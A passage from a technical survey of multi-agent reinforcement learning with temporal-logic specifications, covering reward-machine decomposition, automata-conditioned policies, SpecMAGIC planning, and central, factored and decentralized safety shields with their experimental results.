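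Formulas of the first kind belong to co-safe LTL, a fragment in which, whenever a formula holds, some finite beginning of the trace is enough to show it. Their negations are safety properties. *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (León and Belardinelli, 2020) shows that LTLf formulas can be translated into co-safe LTL by adding a proposition that marks the last step.

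A reward machine that outputs its reward only when a task ends cannot express requirements without an end point, such as patrolling forever. Toro Icarte and colleagues do allow machines that run forever and reward every visit, but an agent that maximises discounted rewards may then prefer frequent visits over guaranteed ones, as we saw with Almanac. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) addresses this by adding the acceptance condition of a Büchi automaton to the reward machine.

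León and Belardinelli brought finite automata into multi-agent learning before Almanac. Their extended Markov game is a product game with one automaton per formula, and they prove that an optimal joint policy for this game is also optimal for the original task. They tested it with two agents in a grid world resembling Minecraft, on sets of ten tasks such as making shears from wood and iron at a workbench. The pair earned more reward than a single agent trained with the corresponding algorithm, because one agent could fetch material while the other waited at the workbench. But each agent had to observe the states of all the automata, including those for parts of the task it had no role in.

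### Splitting a team's machine

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a smaller machine that tracks only its own part of the task. In the paper's main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal, but coloured regions block all three agents until someone presses the button of the same colour. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to the green button. The green button lets agent 3 join agent 2 at the red button, which works only if two agents stand on it at once. Agent 1 can then cross the red region to the goal.

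The team's reward machine has eight states, which we can number by stage:

- 0: no button pressed
- 1: yellow pressed
- 2: green pressed
- 3 and 4: only agent 2, or only agent 3, standing on the red button
- 5: both standing on it
- 6: red pressed
- 7: goal reached

It outputs a reward of 1 on entering stage 7 and 0 otherwise. The split, called a projection, then proceeds as follows:

1. The designer chooses which events each agent sees. Every event must be visible to at least one agent.
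2. For each agent, an algorithm merges any two states linked by an event that the agent does not see, since the agent could not tell them apart.
3. If a visible event now leads from one merged state to two different states, the algorithm merges those two as well. This keeps the machine deterministic.
4. The remaining transitions form the agent's own machine. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team's machine.

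Agent 1 observes three events: "yellow pressed", "red pressed" and "goal reached". It does not observe the events that link stages 1 to 5, so those stages merge into a single state and its machine has only four states.

| Agent | Events it sees | Its own task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow, red, goal | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
| 2 | yellow, green, red, and its own steps on and off the red button | Wait for yellow, press green, stand on red until it is pressed |
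| 3 | green, red, and its own steps on and off the red button | Wait for green, stand on red until it is pressed |

### When the parts are equivalent to the whole

Some choices of which events each agent sees change the task. If agent 1 does not see "red pressed", its machine requires only yellow followed by the goal, and neither of the other agents' machines includes the goal. A sequence in which agent 1 reaches the goal before anyone presses red would complete all three agents' machines but not the team's.

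To detect such cases, an algorithm first builds the parallel composition of the agents' machines, a single machine that runs them side by side. An event that several agents share must move all of their machines at once, while other events can occur in any order the individual machines allow. The algorithm then checks whether this composition is bisimilar to the team's machine, meaning that each can match every transition and reward of the other and continue to do so. If the check fails, the designer can let the agents observe more events and repeat it.

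Neary and colleagues prove that, if the check succeeds, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when the part visible to each agent completes that agent's task. Extending this result to runs in the environment requires two more conditions. The agents' own event detectors must together report the same events as a detector that sees the whole team. The agents must also synchronise on shared events, so that "red pressed" counts only when all three agents confirm it. They therefore have to communicate at these moments, but not at every step.

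The theorem also gives bounds on the team's chance of success. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its own task when the whole team acts together, and V is the probability that the team completes its task, then

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the team succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. With ten such agents, the lower bound falls to 0.5, because in the worst case their failures never coincide.

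### Training the agents separately

Each agent can now train alone, which removes the non-stationarity caused by teammates who are also learning. Random signals replace the missing teammates. Whenever a shared event could occur from the agent's point of view, the training program confirms it with probability 0.3. For example, agent 2 waits a few steps until it receives the signal that yellow has been pressed.

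Neary and colleagues tested this method against three others on a 10 × 10 grid. In a task where two agents meet and then go to separate goals, it found a successful policy more than ten times faster than a central learner, although a hierarchical method did slightly better. With ten agents, it was the only method tested that learned the task within the allowed training. The central learner was not an option with ten agents, since it would have needed to store about two billion values for just three. In the buttons task, the new method's policy finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical method's.

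With values stored in tables, each agent's learning converges to an optimal policy for its own training task, but this does not guarantee that the team is optimal or even succeeds. The bounds above use success probabilities for agents acting together, whereas each agent trains with imaginary teammates who always do their part eventually. Neary and colleagues also assume that an agent's movements depend only on its own position and action, which rules out agents blocking each other.

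Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, argue that this assumption is often impractical. They also point out that a split can pass the equivalence test and still be a bad choice. In their example, two of three robots must meet at headquarters before the team visits two repair stations, and only one robot at a time can enter a hazardous region. Many splits are valid, but the best one depends on the map and the hazard, which the reward machine does not represent.

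Shah and colleagues therefore learn the split during training. Their program generates valid splits, favouring those that give each agent few events and all agents a similar number. It tries one split per episode, usually favouring those that have worked well but still exploring the rest. All agents train together in the same environment, and each sees the team's progress as well as its own task, so an agent that has finished can learn to get out of the way.

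The equivalence test can also be too strict. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes it by adding known causal facts about the environment to both sides of the comparison. In the buttons task, the red region blocks agent 1 from reaching the goal until someone presses the red button. With this fact added, the split in which agent 1 does not see "red pressed" would pass the test.

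### One policy for many automata

All the methods so far need retraining when the task changes. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a policy that takes the task as an input. Their method, ACC-MARL, gives each agent a task, encoded as a deterministic finite automaton, at the start of an episode, and the team succeeds only if every agent completes its task. It covers tasks that stay complete once completed, such as "reach token 6 and then token 8" or "reach token 1 while avoiding token 2".

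A pretrained, frozen encoder turns each automaton into a vector, with similar vectors for similar tasks. At every step, the program updates the automata and removes whatever is no longer relevant, so once an agent has reached token 6, its task becomes "reach token 8". Each agent's policy network receives the vectors for all agents' tasks, along with the full state of the environment from the agent's own position. It needs the other agents' tasks to decide whether to help them, for instance by standing on a button that opens a door.

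If agents were rewarded only for completing all the tasks, rewards would be too rare to learn from, so each agent also receives a bonus for completing its own. The bonus is designed not to change which joint policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent receives 0.9 when it finishes and then loses 0.1 at each later step. Over a long enough run, the discounted losses cancel the gain.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained teams of two and four agents on random automata with up to five states, in grid worlds with locked rooms. They then tested the policies on new automata of the same kind and on automata with up to ten states. They had no earlier method for the same problem to compare with, so they tested versions of their own method with parts removed. Without the bonus, no version learned a good policy. In the two-agent worlds, policies that had to remember their progress instead of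 receiving updated automata succeeded at most half the time. The table shows the success rates with the pretrained encoder and with an encoder learned alongside the policy.

| World | Up to 5 states, pretrained | Up to 5 states, learned | Up to 10 states, pretrained | Up to 10 states, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, 2 agents | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rooms, 2 agents | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
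| Buttons, 4 agents | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Rooms, 4 agents | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The pretrained encoder clearly helps with four agents but not with two. The policies can handle new tasks of familiar size, but success falls sharply on the larger automata, even with the best encoder for each world.

The trained networks can also help assign tasks. Each agent estimates how well the team will do under a given assignment, and the team picks the assignment with the highest total of these estimates. In the four-agent rooms world, this raised the success rate from 0.80 to 0.83. The program has to compare every possible assignment, of which there are 24 for four agents and more than 3.6 million for ten.

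Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that their reformulated game has the same optimal value as the original problem as the discount approaches 1, so the agents are learning the right objective. But the training algorithm, a form of neural-network policy optimisation in which each agent learns independently, isn't guaranteed to reach that optimum, and the success rates above show that some policies end up far from perfect.

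### Planning with small subtasks

*SpecMAGIC* uses a central planner to break the specification into small subtasks, each consisting of something to reach and something to avoid. Each agent's network receives only its current subtask and its own sensor readings, rather than the full formula, so it can follow a new formula as long as it has learned the subtasks.

A specification in *SpecMAGIC* has one LTL formula per agent, plus requirements that link the agents. "Enter Req inspect" means that an inspection must come before the first entry, which in LTL is ¬enter U inspect. "Sync" requires at least a given number of agents to satisfy a condition at the same step, and "Async" allows them to do so at different steps. LTL can already express these requirements, but the operators make specifications much shorter. Requiring any five of ten agents to meet in a region would otherwise take a formula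 with 252 alternatives, one for each group of five.

The planner translates each formula into its own Büchi automaton and extracts sequences of subtasks that would satisfy the formula. It then combines these sequences step by step, choosing at random which formulas to advance and rejecting combinations that conflict. If robot 1 should reach the blue region next, but another requirement forbids this until robot 2 has reached green, the planner has to send robot 2 to green first. The planner replans whenever an automaton changes state during the run.

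This avoids building one automaton for the whole specification. That automaton averaged about 99 states in tests with three agents and about 1,800 with five. With ten agents, the program could not finish building it within an hour, and the largest one observed had more than 118,000 states. The planner's search tree had only about 13 nodes for ten agents, and planning took under nine seconds.

The networks train on random subtasks, without the planner. *SpecMAGIC* compares the result with ACC-MARL for three agents that move continuously among coloured regions and sense their surroundings by lidar. The shorter tasks in the table come from ACC-MARL's training distribution, and the longer ones lie outside it. ACC-MARL has no scores in the lower rows because it does not support requirements that link agents.

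| Requirements | ACC-MARL, shorter | SpecMAGIC, shorter | ACC-MARL, longer | SpecMAGIC, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks only | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| With ordering between agents | – | 0.94 | – | 0.84 |
| With counts of agents | – | 0.95 | – | 0.94 |
| With both | – | 0.91 | – | 0.83 |

The large gap comes only partly from how the two methods handle specifications. ACC-MARL assumes that each agent sees the full state, which lidar does not provide, and it succeeded only 77% of the time here even on simple tasks that just involve reaching regions. SpecMAGIC also uses a central planner during the run, which ACC-MARL does not have.

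The same networks, trained with three, five or ten agents, could also control teams of the other two sizes without retraining, but they performed noticeably worse on teams larger than the one they were trained with.

SpecMAGIC can also plan for requirements without an end point, such as visiting two regions again and again. The planner repeats the recurring part of a plan twice and then plans again as the run continues. With individual patrol tasks, the agents violated the specification in 5% of runs of up to 2,000 steps. In the other runs, the automaton with the fewest visits to accepting states averaged about 11. Adding ordering and count requirements raised violations to 16% and lowered that average to about six. As with Almanac, no finite run can show that the visits would continue forever.

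Two theorems show that any plan the planner returns satisfies the specification and that, if a suitable plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. When the agents carry out the plan, a network may still fail to reach a region or may enter a forbidden one on the way, and neither theorem limits how often this happens.

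## Central and factored shields built from temporal formulas

The methods so far train agents to satisfy a specification but do not stop them from violating it while they learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues instead use an LTL safety formula as a hard filter on joint actions. Their method extends Alshiekh and colleagues' single-agent shield and was the first to guarantee that several agents learning at the same time satisfy LTL safety formulas.

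### Two robots in a row of six cells

In the running example, a blue robot is in cell 3 and an orange robot is in cell 4 of a six-cell row. At each step, each robot moves left, moves right or stays. A robot earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 in a collision.

The shield needs less information than the robots do. To prevent collisions, it only has to observe the distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's. Here d is −1. There are 36 pairs of positions but only 11 possible distances, from −5 to 5.

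The safety formula is as follows, with blue's action first in each pair:

```
G ¬( d = 0
     ∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay)))
     ∨ (d = 1 ∧ ((stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay))) )
```

The first line forbids the robots from being in the same cell. The second forbids three joint actions when blue is immediately to the left of orange, and the third is its mirror image. The pair (right, left) needs its own entry because the robots would swap cells by driving through each other, and the distance would go from −1 to 1 without being 0.

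If every move succeeds, the nine joint actions at distance −1 divide up like this:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue moves left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | unsafe | safe | safe |
| **Blue moves right** | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

### From the formula to the shield

The synthesis takes place before training and has five steps:

1. The designer describes the environment by a coarse abstraction, an automaton that reads observations and joint actions. In the example, it records how each joint action changes the distance.
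2. A program translates the safety formula into a second automaton, which reads the same letters and moves to a "broken" state when the formula is violated.
3. The program combines the two automata into a two-player safety game. A state of the game is a pair of automaton states. In each round, the environment picks an observation, and then the agents, who count as one player, pick a joint action. The agents win if the formula's automaton never breaks.
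4. The program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agents can keep winning forever, whatever the environment does.
5. It turns the game and the winning region into a machine that corrects joint actions during the run.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to find the winning region by working backwards. The program starts with the states in which the formula is already broken. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the game into this set, whatever the agents do, and repeats this step until no more states can be added. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the agents have at least one action that keeps the game inside the region. The time needed is proportional to the size of the game, which may be very large.

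The winning region lets the shield block joint actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose blue is in cell 2 and orange is in cell 4, so the distance is −2. The formula allows every joint action at this distance. But if the robots choose (right, left), both enter cell 3, and the formula is violated at the next step whatever they do. That state is therefore outside the winning region, so the shield blocks (right, left).

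Alshiekh and colleagues give an example that requires more foresight. A water tank must never reach 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once open, has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield keeps it shut whenever the level is above 93 litres. This threshold is computed by solving the game and isn't part of the formula.

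The finished shield is a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output on each transition. Its input is the current observation and the agents' proposed joint action. If that action keeps the game in the winning region, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it outputs a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

Suppose the robots in the row of six cells propose (stay, left). Orange would drive into blue, so the shield outputs (stay, stay) instead. Both robots receive their usual rewards for (stay, stay), and orange also receives a penalty of −1 because the shield changed its action. Orange can therefore learn to avoid the move without colliding.

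The safety guarantee does not depend on the penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even with the penalty, the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### What minimal interference means

A shield that made every robot stand still forever would prevent collisions too. The requirement of minimal interference rules out such solutions.

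Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their single-agent shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, allowing it would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The real environment may not carry that risk, so a more detailed abstraction can allow more actions.

With several agents, the shield must also change as few agents' actions as possible, but this requirement does not always determine which agent should give way. The shield could also correct (stay, left) to (left, left), which moves blue out of the way and again changes only one action.

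The rule can lead to a correction that few designers would choose. If the robots propose (right, left) from neighbouring cells, stopping both changes two actions, while turning one around so that both move in the same direction changes only one. Under the rule, the shield should therefore make one robot retreat while the other keeps going.

### Factored shields

A central shield must account for the joint actions of the whole team, so the game used to synthesise it grows exponentially with the number of robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesise one for more than two robots on their grid maps.

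Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, reached a similar limit with a line of three cars, two of which had learning agents. They stopped the central synthesis after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 to 50, central synthesis took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for a separate shield per car.

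ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and synthesise one shield for each. In the row of six cells, shield 1 covers cells 1 to 3 and shield 2 covers cells 4 to 6. Each shield checks the robots in its region, up to a fixed maximum. Its game includes every possible combination of robots, so the program does not have to recompute the shield when robots enter or leave.

Each step has three phases:

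1. **Factorisation.** The program assigns each robot to the shield for its region. If a robot's action would take it across a border, the program assigns it to both shields, and translates the action into "leave" for the old region and "join" for the new one.
2. **Shielding.** Each shield checks its robots' actions and replaces unsafe ones with a default safe action, in this case "stay".
3. **Coordination.** A robot crosses the border only if both shields accept its requests. Otherwise it takes the default action and receives the penalty.

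Suppose blue stays in cell 3 while orange tries to move there from cell 4. Shield 1 receives the joint action (stay, join), which would put both robots in cell 3, so it replaces "join" with "stay". Shield 2 checks only its own region, so it accepts orange's request to leave. The two outputs conflict, and the coordination phase keeps orange in cell 4.

This refusal could put other robots in danger. For example, a green robot in cell 5 might try to move into cell 4 at the same step. The move would be safe if orange left as planned, but with orange still there, the two would collide. Shield 2 prevents the collision because its game includes the possibility that a request to leave fails. It treats cell 4 as occupied until orange has gone, so green has to wait in cell 5.

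The safety proof follows the same cases. If no robot crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region safe. If both shields accept a crossing, it is safe in both regions. If the new region's shield rejects the crossing, the robot stays where it is, which the old region's shield already accounts for. The proof omits the case where only the old region's shield rejects the crossing. This case is harmless for collisions because the new region ends up with one fewer robot than its shield accounted for.

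The argument requires a default action that is always available and safe, which a robot that can stop at once has but a car at high speed does not. It must also be possible to split the specification by region. Collision avoidance can be split this way because only nearby robots can collide, but a rule that at most three robots may move at once anywhere on the map cannot, because no single shield monitors all the robots.

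Factored shields can also slow robots down. Under a central shield, a line of robots can move left together, since each robot leaves its cell just as the next one enters it. At a border between two factored shields, the robot behind has to wait until the one in front has crossed.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) tested factored shields with four robots on grid maps. The robots did not collide, but they needed more steps to reach their targets than with the paper's dynamic shields, which merge when robots come close and split when they move apart. Factored shields also could not handle an unbounded space, because the designer has to build a shield for every region in advance.

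Dynamic shields save computation by checking only a fixed number of steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues object that this does not guarantee safety indefinitely. If a vehicle needs ten steps to brake and the shield checks only five, the shield may let it reach a state where a crash is unavoidable.

Brorholt and colleagues also criticise factored shields, because these shields save much computation only if very few agents ever interact. If a region's shield has to allow for many robots at once, it grows exponentially, as a central shield does.

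### How the shields performed

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested whether larger penalties could replace a shield. They trained two robots on each of four grid maps and gradually increased the penalty for a collision. With independent Q-learning, even high penalties did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the robots avoided the penalty by giving up on their targets. With CQ-learning, in which robots take each other into account only where they detect conflicts, fairly small penalties prevented most collisions, but not all.

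In the main comparison, a robot earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot. The table shows the average reward after 1,000 training episodes, with collisions in brackets. The averages come from ten independent runs with ten evaluation episodes each.

| Map | Independent, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
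|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.20 (20.30) | 89.53 (0.40) | 93.85 (0) | 93.74 (0) |
| Pentagon | −19.17 (11.60) | 88.96 (0.20) | 88.44 (0) | 84.88 (0) |
| MIT | 77.33 (0) | 30.38 (0.90) | 73.94 (0) | 37.96 (0) |
| SUNY | −160.18 (72.60) | 84.78 (0.30) | 88.44 (0) | 83.77 (0) |

Both kinds of shield eliminated collisions during training and evaluation. The central shield also increased CQ-learning's reward on three of the four maps and reduced it slightly on the fourth, Pentagon. Removing dangerous actions gives the robots less to explore, so safety and good performance do not necessarily conflict.

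Agents with factored shields earned less reward than agents with the central shield on every map, and less than agents using unshielded CQ-learning on two. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that delays at borders may be responsible. But on the MIT map, runs with factored shields were only about 1.6 steps longer on average than runs with the central shield. Those extra steps reduce the reward by less than two points, so delays cannot explain a gap of 36 points.

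The best result on the MIT map came from independent learning without a shield. Its robots had no collisions in the evaluation and took an average of 20.8 steps, close to the optimum of 18. This does not guarantee safety, and the same algorithm had by far the most collisions on the other three maps. However, the central shield's large gain on the MIT map was measured against unshielded CQ-learning, which did unusually badly there. Testing independent learning with a shield would have shown how much of the difference came from the learning algorithm, but no such test was run.

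Another experiment used four agents moving on a plane, with positions rounded to the nearest 0.1. The learning algorithm was MADDPG, a deep-learning method in which each agent also learns to predict the others' policies. A central shield was not feasible with four agents, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used factored shields. Unshielded agents collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in the "cross" task and about 14,419 times in the "antipodal" task. Agents with factored shields had no collisions in either task.

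Rewards in the "cross" task were similar with and without shields. In the "antipodal" task, the unshielded agents earned more. A collision reduced their reward by only 1 point, so colliding may have been worthwhile.

The programs synthesised every shield in these experiments within two minutes. But all six test problems involved only two or four agents, and the only safety requirement was to avoid collisions. The results therefore provide little evidence about formulas that depend on a longer history, such as the water tank's three-second rule.

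It is also unclear how a shield affects learning in general. For a single agent, Könighofer and colleagues explain that an algorithm that converges without a shield still converges with a fixed one, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. Most multi-agent algorithms have no general convergence guarantee to preserve. In the experiments above, learning stabilized with and without shields.

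### What the guarantee depends on

A central shield can be proved safe because the run starts in the winning region, every joint action the shield allows keeps it there, and no state in the region violates the formula. The proof requires a sound abstraction, correct observations and a central monitor.

A sound abstraction allows for everything the real environment can do. If it also allows for impossible events, the shield is still safe but more cautious. Suppose blue is in cell 1, orange is in cell 2, and both choose left. The table of joint actions above lists (left, left) as safe, but if a wall stops blue, orange will drive into blue. An abstraction that assumes every move succeeds is therefore unsound at the ends of the row.

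The designer can fix this by allowing the distance to become 0 after (left, left). But a shield that observes only the distance cannot distinguish the end of the row from the middle, so it would now have to block (left, left) everywhere. If the shield also observes whether a robot is next to a wall, it can block the action only where necessary, but this makes the game larger.

An unsound abstraction can void the guarantee. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the game, the agents win automatically if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, so the shield is not designed to handle such events. Xiao and colleagues' dynamic shields prevented all collisions when the dynamics were known. In a variant without a braking action, the shields relied on an imperfect model of the dynamics learned by a neural network, and the measured safety rate stayed above 90% but fell by up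 to 5% as the number of agents rose from four to eight. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics in practice.

Even a sound abstraction does not help if the observations are wrong. If a sensor reports a distance of −2 when it is really −1, the shield will allow (right, stay), and blue will hit orange. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about vision systems, where a shield can keep a robot out of states marked as collisions but cannot ensure that the camera recognises an obstacle.

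An error of this sort may also take the robots outside the winning region, where no action guarantees safety. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing. If the starting state is outside the region, no shield exists for the formula, and the designer has to relax the requirement. This can easily happen because the game treats a one-in-a-million event like any other possibility.

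The central monitor must receive every robot's proposed action, correct the joint action and return it before any robot moves. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis point out in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this assumes instantaneous communication, which is often unrealistic. Factored shields do not remove the problem, because the coordination phase compares the outputs of neighbouring shields at every crossing.

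Without such a monitor, each robot would need its own list of permitted actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that these lists can exclude good joint actions if every listed action has to be safe whatever the other agents do. For the two robots in neighbouring cells, blue's list would contain only "left" and orange's only "right". Six of their nine joint actions are safe, but the lists would allow only the one in which the robots move apart.

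## Shields that work without a central controller

Two robots, A and B, face each other across a doorway. At each step, each robot can enter or wait, and they collide only if both enter. A central shield blocks that one joint action and allows the other three. If each robot instead has its own list of permitted actions, every combination of listed actions has to be safe, and no pair of lists allows exactly the three safe joint actions:

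| A's list | B's list | Joint actions this allows |
|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | both wait |
| enter, wait | wait | both wait, or only A enters |
| wait | enter, wait | both wait, or only B enters |
| enter, wait | enter, wait | all four, including the collision |

If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait forever. Giving one robot the right of way is better, but it still rules out the safe joint action in which that robot waits and the other enters. In a version of the example by Adalat and colleagues, the team gets the most reward when one particular robot enters and the other waits, so giving the wrong robot the right of way rules out the best joint action.

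### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues synthesise a central shield and then split it into one shield per agent before training starts. For each state of the central shield and each possible observation, their algorithm builds the agents' lists as follows:

1. It picks any joint action that the central shield allows and puts each agent's part of it on that agent's list.
2. It considers one more action for one agent and works out every joint action that this would make possible, given the other agents' current lists.
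3. If the central shield allows all of these joint actions, the algorithm adds the new action to the list. Otherwise it rejects it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has considered every action of every agent.

In the earlier example of two robots in neighbouring cells, blue is to the left of orange and six joint actions are safe. If the algorithm starts with both robots staying, it can add "left" for blue and "right" for orange, but it must reject the moves towards each other. The lists then allow four of the six safe joint actions. If it starts with the robots moving apart and considers blue's actions first, it can allow blue every action because orange's only allowed action is to move right. It then can't add any actions for orange, so the lists allow only three joint actions. Both results are safe, but the algorithm doesn't search for the one that allows more joint actions.

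The individual shields must also stay synchronized. A central shield updates its state using the joint action, but an individual shield has only its own agent's action and the next observation. Suppose each of several agents controls a valve and can observe how much water flows through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. If an open valve sometimes lets no water through, an agent that observes no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether that valve is open. A central shield might move to a different state in each case. The algorithm therefore also rejects an action if it would leave an agent unable to determine the next shield state.

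The agents do not communicate after the split, and they do not need to see the whole environment. But they must all be able to work out the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions.

In a grid world where two robots have 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 and the individual shields 22.07. In a second task, where the agents have momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These differences are small partly because the averages cover all shield states, including those where the agents are far apart and neither needs the right of way. The individual shields are stricter when the agents are close and coordination matters.

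Neither kind of shield allowed any violations. Rewards on the grid maps were mostly similar, but with random starting positions, agents with individual shields scored 80.3 against 88.4 on one map and 73.1 against 78.1 on another. In the momentum task, when agents could see positions but not velocities, those with individual shields did better, scoring 80.5 against 70.8 from random starts. Unshielded agents scored 33.2 and committed about 116 violations in 100 test episodes.

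A stricter shield can lead to higher rewards. A later paper by the same researchers suggests this happens because a central shield can block an action at one moment and allow it at another for reasons the agent can't see. This looks like non-stationarity to an agent that learns independently, whereas an individual shield always makes the same decision given the same information.

Splitting a central shield still requires synthesizing it first. In the grid world, building the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Before simplification, the central shield had 71,130 states for just two robots.

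### When agents see different things

Requiring agents to share information is a strong requirement, since robots on opposite sides of a wall see different things. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) removes this requirement. Each agent has a list of actions for each of its own observations. Because several states can look the same to an agent, each list may contain only actions that are permitted in all of those states.

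Splitting the safe joint actions into a separate list for each agent can leave an agent with no allowed actions. Suppose two robots must turn the same way in one state and opposite ways in another, and only robot 1 can tell the states apart. If the split makes robot 1 always turn left, robot 2 has to turn left in one state and right in the other, which it can't do. If the split makes robot 2 always turn left, robot 1 can adapt and both robots are safe. The choice of which agent adapts to the other therefore has to suit what each agent can see, and the choices for different states depend on each other.

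Trying every combination would take too long, so Melcer and colleagues turn the problem into a Boolean formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy it. The formula requires one safe split for each state and at least one permitted action for each observation. The general problem is undecidable, so the method sometimes reports failure even when suitable shields exist.

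The test used a dark grid world where two agents have to move at every step and can see only adjacent cells. An agent can switch on a flashlight that reveals the other agent up to five cells away, but the flashlight then takes several steps to recharge. The SAT-based method was the only one tested that could split the shield here. The table shows average rewards on a 6 × 6 grid with random starts. "Memory" is the number of earlier observations each shield could use, and the last column gives violations per 100 episodes in brackets.

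| Recharge time | Local, no memory | Local, memory 1 | Local, memory 2 | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

All the shields prevented violations, but the local ones reduced reward more when the agents could use their flashlights less often. Memory recovered much of this loss, because an agent that has just seen the other one knows roughly where it can be a step later. However, the split took longer with memory, rising from less than 0.1 seconds without it to 3 seconds with one earlier observation and 273 seconds with two.

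A shield can also keep track of every state that fits its agent's observations so far. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) build such shields from a short program in which the designer specifies which states may come next. Their method works even for two blind agents whose observations never change. The shields count the steps and lead both agents through a fixed sequence of safe positions to their targets.

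In tests with randomly acting agents, the shields prevented all collisions but sometimes ran out of actions that they could guarantee to be safe. With three agents on a crowded 4 × 4 grid, this happened in 41% of runs when the agents could see one cell away and in 2% when they could see two. A stricter shield never ran out of safe actions, but it often kept the agents where they were, and every agent reached its target in less than 1% of runs. Judging a local shield therefore requires knowing how often it runs out of safe actions and how often the agents finish their task, as well as how many collisions occur.

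### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues synthesise each agent's shield from a smaller model that contains only what that agent observes, instead of building a central shield. This takes much less computation, but an agent often can't stay safe without some information about how the others behave.

In the main example, ten cars drive in a line. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and the other nine learn. Each learning car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. No shield can guarantee this for a car in the middle of the line, because the car behind might hit it. A crash stops both cars, and a stopped car can no longer control its distance to the car in front.

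Each shield can rely on guarantees that other shields already provide, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. In a line of cars, nothing follows the last car, so its shield can guarantee without any assumptions that the car never hits the one in front. The designer can then build the next car's shield on the assumption that nothing will hit that car from behind, and continue up the line.

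The order prevents circular reasoning, which can make the shields unsafe. Suppose each robot at the doorway has a shield that guarantees "there is never a collision". If A's shield may assume B's guarantee, collisions no longer occur in its model, so it doesn't block "enter". If B's shield may likewise assume A's guarantee, both robots enter and both guarantees fail. With a fixed order, A's shield comes first and can't assume anything, so A has to wait. B's shield can then assume that A waits and let B enter. The agent whose shield comes first has to yield, so the order also determines the right of way.

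The agents can also learn in sequence, which Brorholt and colleagues call cascading learning. Each agent trains only after every agent that affects its observations has finished training, and its policy then stays fixed. This removes the non-stationarity, because the policies that affect an agent's observations no longer change while it learns. In the line of cars, the shields have ruled out crashes from behind, so what a car observes depends only on the cars in front of it. The cars therefore learn from front to back, the reverse of the order in which the designer builds their shields. If two agents affect each other's observations, no such order exists and the algorithm stops with an error.

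The second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units that pass material to each other and to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two units can't avoid running empty on its own because its external supplier is too slow to meet the consumer's peak demand. The designers therefore required every unit to keep some material in its tank, which is stricter than the original safety requirement.

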